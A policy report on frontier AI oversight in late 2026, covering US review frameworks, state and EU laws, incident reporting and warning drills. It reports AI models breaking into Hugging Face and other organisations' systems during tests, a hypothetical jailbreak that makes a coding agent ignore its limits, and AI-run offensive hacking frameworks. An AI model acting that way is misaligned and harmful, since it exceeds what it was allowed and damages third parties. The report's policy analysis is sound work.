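On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary AI safety tests were ready, but did not immediately say what they measured or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The White House invited companies to discuss its AI framework the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It would not say what the framework contained,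 who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question had become pressing in September, when the White House asked American developers to keep new models from British testers.

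The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. The government quickly produced 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of substance was blacked out.

CAISI has halted its published model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that officials had told the centre to pause them while agencies carried out the executive order.

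Senator Ted Budd, a member of the president's own Republican Party, also objected. In a letter released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that publishing findings helps outside researchers and keeps American companies competitive. For example, CAISI had published security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

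Since the pause, NIST has still listed guidance on AI incidents, the joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. An American hospital can therefore read its government's findings on some Chinese models but may find nothing comparable on the American models it is more likely to buy.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, though it concedes that no single step created one. It bases its argument on the order of events. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what could happen to a company in a dispute with the administration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to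 withdraw Fable voluntarily.

The Center is progressive, but the criticism also comes from the right. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the libertarian analyst Adam Thierer said the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic", and worried about the treatment of companies out of political favour. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised the executive order for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

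The administration has a good formal answer, since the order compels nobody and a White House official said that companies decide when to release their models. The June controls followed a report of a jailbreak, when there was not yet a review framework for Anthropic to refuse to join. Two cases also can't establish how officials would treat a company that politely declined a review.

Still, developers have a reason not to decline a review. The Commerce Department has shown that it can take a model off the market within hours by letter, without issuing a public rule. A company with products worth billions of dollars will probably agree to a review, regardless of the order's language on licensing. In practice, the arrangement puts much the same pressure on the largest developers as a licence would, but without the published standards, written reasons and appeals that normally protect an applicant.

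There are sound reasons for keeping some of the process secret and flexible. Secrecy keeps test questions out of training data. Scale AI kept its chemistry test private for this reason, an executive told FedScoop. Publishing detailed results could also show attackers which techniques work. Flexibility matters because ordinary rulemaking might take a year, and models' hacking ability can grow several times over in that time.

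Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Mayer Brown says the department could later replace its letters to individual companies with a published control based on technical criteria.

But these reasons do not justify hiding the procedure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades, the government published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies knew when they needed permission, but it kept its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by announcing, for instance, that it will review any model that can take over a simulated corporate network without help. Developers would then know what to expect, and the government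 would not have to reveal the network.

De Mooy also proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. Each review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as release with conditions, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. Once a year the government would publish the number of reviews, how long they took and how they ended, without disclosing test questions or software flaws.

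Automatically releasing models at the deadline could put pressure on testers who find something alarming on the last day. Allowing the government to extend the restriction addresses this, provided Congress has given it a power that clearly applies. The lawsuit over the June letter shows why relying on an old export law is risky for both sides.

Licensing open-weight models would also raise a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether publishing model weights counts as speech, but would build free-speech protections into a licensing system either way.

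### Separating standard-setting from verification

In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors. This would add an outside check on the NSA, which helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Defense Department would designate the centres, which could include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

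The arrangement is modelled on FedRAMP, under which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies authorise them. If the NSA's tests missed one dangerous model in ten, and an assessor checking those tests caught half of the errors, the system would miss one in twenty. The gain would be smaller if the assessor used the same tools and assumptions as the NSA and so made the same mistakes.

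The centres are independent of AI developers but depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor may hesitate to tell its sponsor that a classified test is badly designed. Its reports would be harder to ignore if they also went to Congress or an inspector general.

The NSA also uses these models, and in a memorandum of 5 June the president told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced ones broadly available to their staff. The NSA's interest in using the models strengthens the case for having someone else assess them as well.

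### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can turn the voluntary review into a general duty. Several proposals were under discussion in summer 2026, and none had yet become law:

- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.
- A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.
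- H.R. 9363, in a text from the House Science Committee (2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST within 60 days of becoming law.
- The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are early attempts to address dangerous models and the government's power to restrict them.

H.R. 9363 would do little to compel developers, but it would give the government's testing work a basis in statute, so an administration could no longer close the centre on its own authority.

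The Center for American Progress, a sharp critic of the administration, wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, which courts could review and Congress could overrule. In June, the AI developer Anthropic asked for a law with a similar outline.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year.

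When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law defines these risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report serious incidents and, normally every three months, send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. These summaries give California some information about internal use, which the public cannot see.

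The law does not specify how safe a model has to be. A company with a weak framework can comply with the law as long as it publishes the framework and follows it. But outsiders can compare the company's promises with its actions, as the Midas Project did in its complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers. That complaint would have had no legal basis without a duty to publish and follow a framework.

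New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with the governor removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it.

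### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring testing and letting a regulator demand access. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though developers of models put on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk.

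Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the models and the computers that hold them. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the data used to train it, and most must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office.

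The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has to show in some other way that it complies with the law. The code's safety chapter lists four risks to assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. They also have to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

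OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine a developer that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

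The first major test of these powers may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month into Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

The outcome may depend on when the Act begins to apply to a model. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents. But under Commission guidelines from 2025, a model's life begins with its main training run, and developers are expected to manage its risks from then on. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strictest duties would have little force before a model reaches the market, which is when several of the most serious incidents of 2026 occurred.

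### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no law requiring frontier developers to test their models or share them with AISI. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in December. Voluntary access has given AISI more practical experience testing frontier models than most regulators have. But AISI lost early access to American models for some weeks in September and October, which showed the weakness of relying on voluntary access. Even a British law might not have prevented this, since a developer could have kept a model off the British market until AISI had tested it.

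China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the company submits its test results and waits for the internet regulator to accept the filing. Under the national testing standard, companies draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable.

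Those questions mostly concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful material, and do little to test whether a model can break into a network or help make a weapon. The rules also do not cover models that a company uses only internally. China's system therefore gives the state strong control over what the public sees from chatbots, but it is weak evidence of how licensing would work for the most dangerous abilities.

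### What compliance costs

There is little evidence on compliance. By December 2025, just over half of the companies that had voluntarily promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so, although the step is simple and public. The US government has not published how many models it has reviewed under its review framework. The clearest measured downside comes from the export controls, which kept the public from using Fable 5 for 19 days.

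Whether a fine changes a company's behaviour depends on what the company saves by breaking the rule. Leaving aside reputation, the fine deters a purely commercial company if

p × F > S

where p is the chance of a penalty, F is its size and S is the saving. Take a company with $20 billion in annual revenue and a new model expected to earn $6 billion a year. Delaying the model by 30 days would cost up to $490 million in sales. If the chance of a penalty is 50%, California's maximum fine for one violation is worth $500,000 to the company, and the EU's maximum is worth $300 million. Neither would be enough to make it accept the delay.

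California's fine could still be enough to make developers publish reports, because publishing one may cost less than $500,000. Enforcing a duty to delay a release requires a stronger measure, which in the EU is the power to take the model off the market.

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who is covered | What triggers duties | What the developer must disclose | Penalty |
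|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Developers that choose to take part | Designation by the NSA's director, based on hacking ability | Nothing by law, though participants give the government up to 30 days' access | None |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (lifted 30 June) | Anthropic | A letter from the Commerce Department | Details needed for a licence | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |
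| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 10^26 FLOP | Safety framework, model reports, risks from internal use, serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Largely the same developers as in California | More than 10^26 FLOP | Safety framework and serious incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
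| EU AI Act (in force, with fines since August 2026) | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | More than 10^25 FLOP or designation, for systemic-risk duties | Summary of training data to the public, and documentation, test results and serious incidents to the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and possible recall |
| United Kingdom (no frontier AI law) | Nobody by law | Agreement with AISI | What the agreement covers | None |
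| China's generative AI rules (in force) | Companies offering services to the public in mainland China | Launching a service that could influence public opinion | Security assessment and registration of algorithms | Warnings, suspension and fines under other laws |

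## Monitoring after release and responding to warnings

Once a model is on sale, governments can learn what earlier tests could not show, such as how many people try to misuse it, what other tools they combine it with and whether their attacks on real targets succeed. Some of this evidence comes from developers, which can see what their customers ask for, and several publish reports on misuse they have stopped. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. Developers also hold usage data, such as the share of requests that concern hacking. A sudden rise in that share could be an early warning, but security testers and criminals may ask for the same exploits, so officials could not tell from the figures how much of the rise was criminal.

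Developers cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, so governments depend on reports from victims to learn about misuse. Incident reports describe single events in detail. Breach statistics count events regardless of which model the attacker used, but they arrive late and seldom record whether AI was involved.

### Reading the rise in attacks of autumn 2026

On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the maintainers of Linux, the widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, and that experts still saw no matching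 rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The rise had therefore begun roughly two to three months before the announcement. If models' hacking horizons were still doubling every 4.7 months, they grew by a third to a half in that time. Because such warnings lag behind the attacks, officials have to assume that the current situation is worse than the latest figure.

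The surge in patches came earlier because defenders were using AI to find flaws before most attackers were. The surge was a useful sign of AI's growing ability, but a poor guide to how attackers would use it. The NCSC found that attackers were spotting old kinds of weakness faster, such as a forgotten access key, and were not exploiting any new kinds.

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, and this autumn it published preliminary counts for the first time. The table combines numbers from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

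| Period | Breaches reported | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate rose fivefold in October, but successful attacks need not have done so. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = successful attacks × organisations affected per attack × share that discover and report it

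If attacks doubled and each affected two and a half times as many companies, reports would also rise fivefold. Many Japanese companies use the same cloud services, so one attack can affect many of them. On 13 November, an attack on the information service KARTE led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had filed its own report, the attack alone would have produced more than the 2,094 reports the commission received between April and mid-October. A private survey counted only 237 breaches in all of November, so it cannot have counted each affected company separately.

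News of large breaches may also prompt companies to search their systems and find older breaches, which are then counted in October. However, the commission's figures leave out banks and telecommunications companies, which lowers the count. A regulator could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of attacks, the number of organisations affected and the dates the attackers got in.

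### How much of the rise comes from AI

*Double Trouble* reports only a general belief that AI helped with many of the breaches in Japan. The British evidence is stronger because it concerns particular tools. Organisations in several sectors told the NCSC about attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out a hacking campaign. These programs were intended for security testers. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

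These programs are noisy, so investigators can often recognise them. The NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. In that case, the number of AI-assisted attacks that investigators identify could fall even as the actual number rises.

Even a correct count of AI-assisted attacks does not show how many would have happened without AI. Suppose investigators find traces of AI tools in 30 of 300 breaches in September and in 500 of 1,000 in October. AI-assisted breaches account for 470 of the 700 additional breaches, or about two-thirds. But if 200 of October's 500 came from criminals who would have succeeded with older tools, AI added only 300 breaches that month. Investigators could improve this estimate by checking whether known criminal groups had switched tools or new groups had appeared.

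Hospitals and companies do not need to wait for the answer, because the NCSC thinks standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The answer matters more to officials deciding what to do about the models. The NCSC traces the attacks to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models, so stricter account checks would hinder their customers, but the checks would not affect the use of open-weight models.

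### Who must report an incident

Breach laws make the victim report. Newer AI laws put a duty on the developer, which may know more about what the model did.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| What counts | Serious incidents, including death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment | Harm from a catastrophic risk. Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with weights, that kills or injures someone. Some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Close to California's definition |
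| Deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act. Under the Code of Practice, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority when danger is imminent | The new office in the state's financial regulator |

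Under the European code, the developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Little is known about which incidents developers have reported. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. OpenAI filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about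 how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The attack injured nobody, and the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A government would want to hear about a model breaking into another company, even if nobody is hurt, before a worse event happens. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists getting enough information about serious incidents as work California still has to do. The state keeps individual reports confidential and is due to start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027.

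### From finder to defender

A report of a danger is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes a reporting process with three roles, adapted from a 2024 proposal by the Federation of American Scientists. A finder discovers the danger, a coordinator judges how serious it is, and a defender reduces it. Mehta's version covers models that companies use internally, but the process would also work for released models.

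Suppose an outside researcher finds a jailbreak that makes one company's coding agent ignore its limits. The researcher sends the coordinator a transcript and says where the company uses the agent and who can reach it. The coordinator asks other companies to try the same method and learns that it also works on a second company's agent, which no single company could have seen. The coordinator passes the case to a working group on cyber threats, which already has a plan. It asks both companies to cut their agents off from sensitive networks, helps them fix the weakness and then tells others. In an extreme case it would alert the National Security Council.

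Mehta wants the working groups to be independent of the company a report concerns, and suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive reports and CAISI do the technical work. Neither has the power to demand reports about AI incidents, so a pilot would have to be voluntary. A coordinator with that much information could misuse it, for instance to punish a company that is out of political favour. Mehta's proposed safeguards include collecting no model weights or user data, punishing officials who use the reports for other purposes, and letting the scheme lapse unless lawmakers renew it.

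The United States has ordered a narrower version for software flaws. *Executive Order 14409* gave the Treasury secretary until 2 July 2026 to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse has three tasks:

- coordinate who scans which software, so that several teams do not search the same program
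- find flaws and confirm that they are real
- decide which repairs come first, and help distribute the patches

The last task is the most valuable. When Anthropic reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers in the spring, some of them asked the company to slow down. If five companies scanned the same program with similar models, its maintainers might receive five reports of the same flaw. A clearinghouse could merge those reports and rank a flaw in hospital software above one in a game. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

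A central list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any spy. It could also tempt the NSA, which breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, to delay some repairs. A published deadline for telling the maintainer would address the risk of delay. The clearinghouse handles only software flaws, so a finding that a model can help make a biological weapon would have to be reported through a different channel.

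### A warning system modelled on bank regulation

The second part of Mehta's proposal ties a company's protections to a measure of risk. It is modeled on Basel III, the international banking rules drawn up after the 2008 financial crisis. Under those rules, a bank with riskier loans has to hold more capital, so its protection grows automatically with its risk.

Mehta calls the corresponding measure for AI Effective Compute-at-Risk:

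ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's training compute. A is a score from 0 to 1 for autonomy, with 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is a similar score for reach, the share of users and other systems the model could affect. The worked example uses an imaginary research agent inside a large AI company.

| Factor | Estimate | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | None | The company disclosed it |
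| A | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 | Broad access to tools and a lasting memory, but no right to deploy code |
| R | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 | About 400 users, but the agent adds code to a pipeline that feeds other systems |

The estimates give 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta uses the upper ends of the ranges instead, so that a company gains nothing by being vague:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

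The model falls into the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10^25. The company must therefore show at least 1,000 weighted hours of expert attacks on the model. Each hour counts for more if the testers are independent and have deep access.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
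| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The model also scores 0.62 on a test of how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. The company would therefore have to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from adding code until after an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for more outside testing.

Mehta calls the access weights and all the thresholds illustrative, to be calibrated in a pilot. The model's tier can depend on their exact values. With autonomy at 0.85, the model enters the top tier when the upper estimate of reach passes 0.196. Two careful evaluators could easily choose 0.19 and 0.20 and so place the model in different tiers, with no way to tell which estimate was right.

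The example also does not quite support Mehta's conclusion that the company's partial disclosure of the agent's tools puts the model in the top tier. The uncertainty about reach decides the result, because even if the company disclosed everything and autonomy were exactly 0.70, the upper estimate of reach would still give 5.25 × 10^25.

Because the scores are relative, a model can also be rated safer without changing. If a competitor's product doubled the reach that counts as 1, this agent's upper score for reach would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and its total would drop to 3.2 × 10^25, below the top tier. Mehta sees the scale's movement with the industry as an advantage, but it means that a fixed threshold permits more risk as the industry expands.

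The testing requirement has a similar weakness. The company is 412 weighted hours short, and could make up the shortfall with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, without bringing in another outside tester. A government institute with full access would need only 412 hours. Requiring a minimum number of hours from outside testers would close this loophole whatever the weights.

To limit gaming, Mehta proposes standard scoring tables, outside audits, and publication of both the company's score and the standard one. Bank regulators took similar steps after banks chose favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Standard tables would make evaluators agree, but the weights could still be wrong. Banks can check their estimates against decades of loan defaults, while AI developers have no comparable record. Mehta acknowledges that the scores could give false assurance.

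Until such a record exists, the score is better suited to choosing which internal systems to inspect than to triggering restrictions automatically. Other parts of the proposal need no weights, so a coordinator could start on them now by recording when the same jailbreak works on two companies' models or when several models cross a dangerous threshold within a few months.

### Preparing for many futures

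Governments usually prepare for crises by ranking threats by likelihood and impact, then planning for the worst ones. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, published in August 2026, argues that this works badly when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. Its example is pandemic influenza, which topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The influenza plans did not account for people spreading a disease without having symptoms, and they failed against COVID-19.

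The alternative is to list capabilities a government might need, such as the ability to shut down a deployed model, and ask how many different futures each would help in. The researchers wrote scenarios for cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control and concentration of power, choosing them for variety without considering likelihood. For each capability, they asked whether it would meet a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how well it would work and how much harm it might do.

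Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy. All but one of the 13 capabilities needed preparation in most scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government with most of them might still fail.

These results are tentative. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. A capability that helps a little in every scenario may also not be decisive in any of them. When the researchers counted only measures that would stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. The choice of scenarios also affects the results, even without any forecast. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an older American planning exercise concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

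Broad preparation is easiest to justify when it is cheap. Naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis costs very little and helps whichever one occurs. Expensive measures such as a vaccine stockpile, which address a single danger, still require some estimate of how likely that danger is. Warning levels are meant to help a government decide when to act, which this method does not do.

### A drill

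Suppose the British government has set a warning level that a model reaches by completing half the steps of an attack on a defended simulated network, and AISI finds that an unreleased model has reached it. The dates below are illustrative.

| By | Who acts | What they do | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | AISI's test leader | Tells the NCSC and the developer | Testing agreement |
| Day 2 | A second AISI team | Repeats the test with the same version, tools and token budget | Testing agreement |
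| Day 3 | A named NCSC official | Declares the level crossed and starts the response | A plan that ministers approved in advance |
| Day 7 | NCSC | Briefs hospitals, power and water companies, then publishes advice | Its advisory role, which binds nobody |
| Day 14 | Sector regulators | Require essential services to list systems they cannot patch within a month | Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 |
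| Day 14 | The science minister | Asks the developer to delay a wider release | None, so the developer may refuse |
| Day 90 | AISI and ministers | Test the newest models and decide whether to go further | Testing agreement and the plan |

In the exercise, the government has the authority to question a water company but not to hold back the model. The gap would be different in an American drill, because CISA can order civilian federal agencies to repair their systems but can only advise a private hospital.

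Officials should run the drill with real people and time each step, as Mehta recommends for his own scheme. If confirming the result takes three weeks instead of two days, they need to lower the warning level. They should also check that the slowest defenders, such as hospitals, would be among the first to be warned.

Two models solved Zero Energy, the hardest hacking range AISI has built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Britain's NCSC responded on 1 December 2026 with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A warning level based on partial progress rather than complete solutions might have given organisations longer to prepare.

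### Warnings across borders

Close allies already issue joint public warnings about AI. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would transform hacking within months. Rivals have fewer ways to communicate, but in September the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported.

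Such a channel could be most useful when a model causes harm that nobody intended. During a test, OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. If it had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. A quick message could prevent retaliation, but only if Beijing believed it. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on which events to report, how soon, and what evidence to send, such as the model's activity logs. The American side would also need to hear from the company within hours, sooner than even New York's 72-hour deadline requires.
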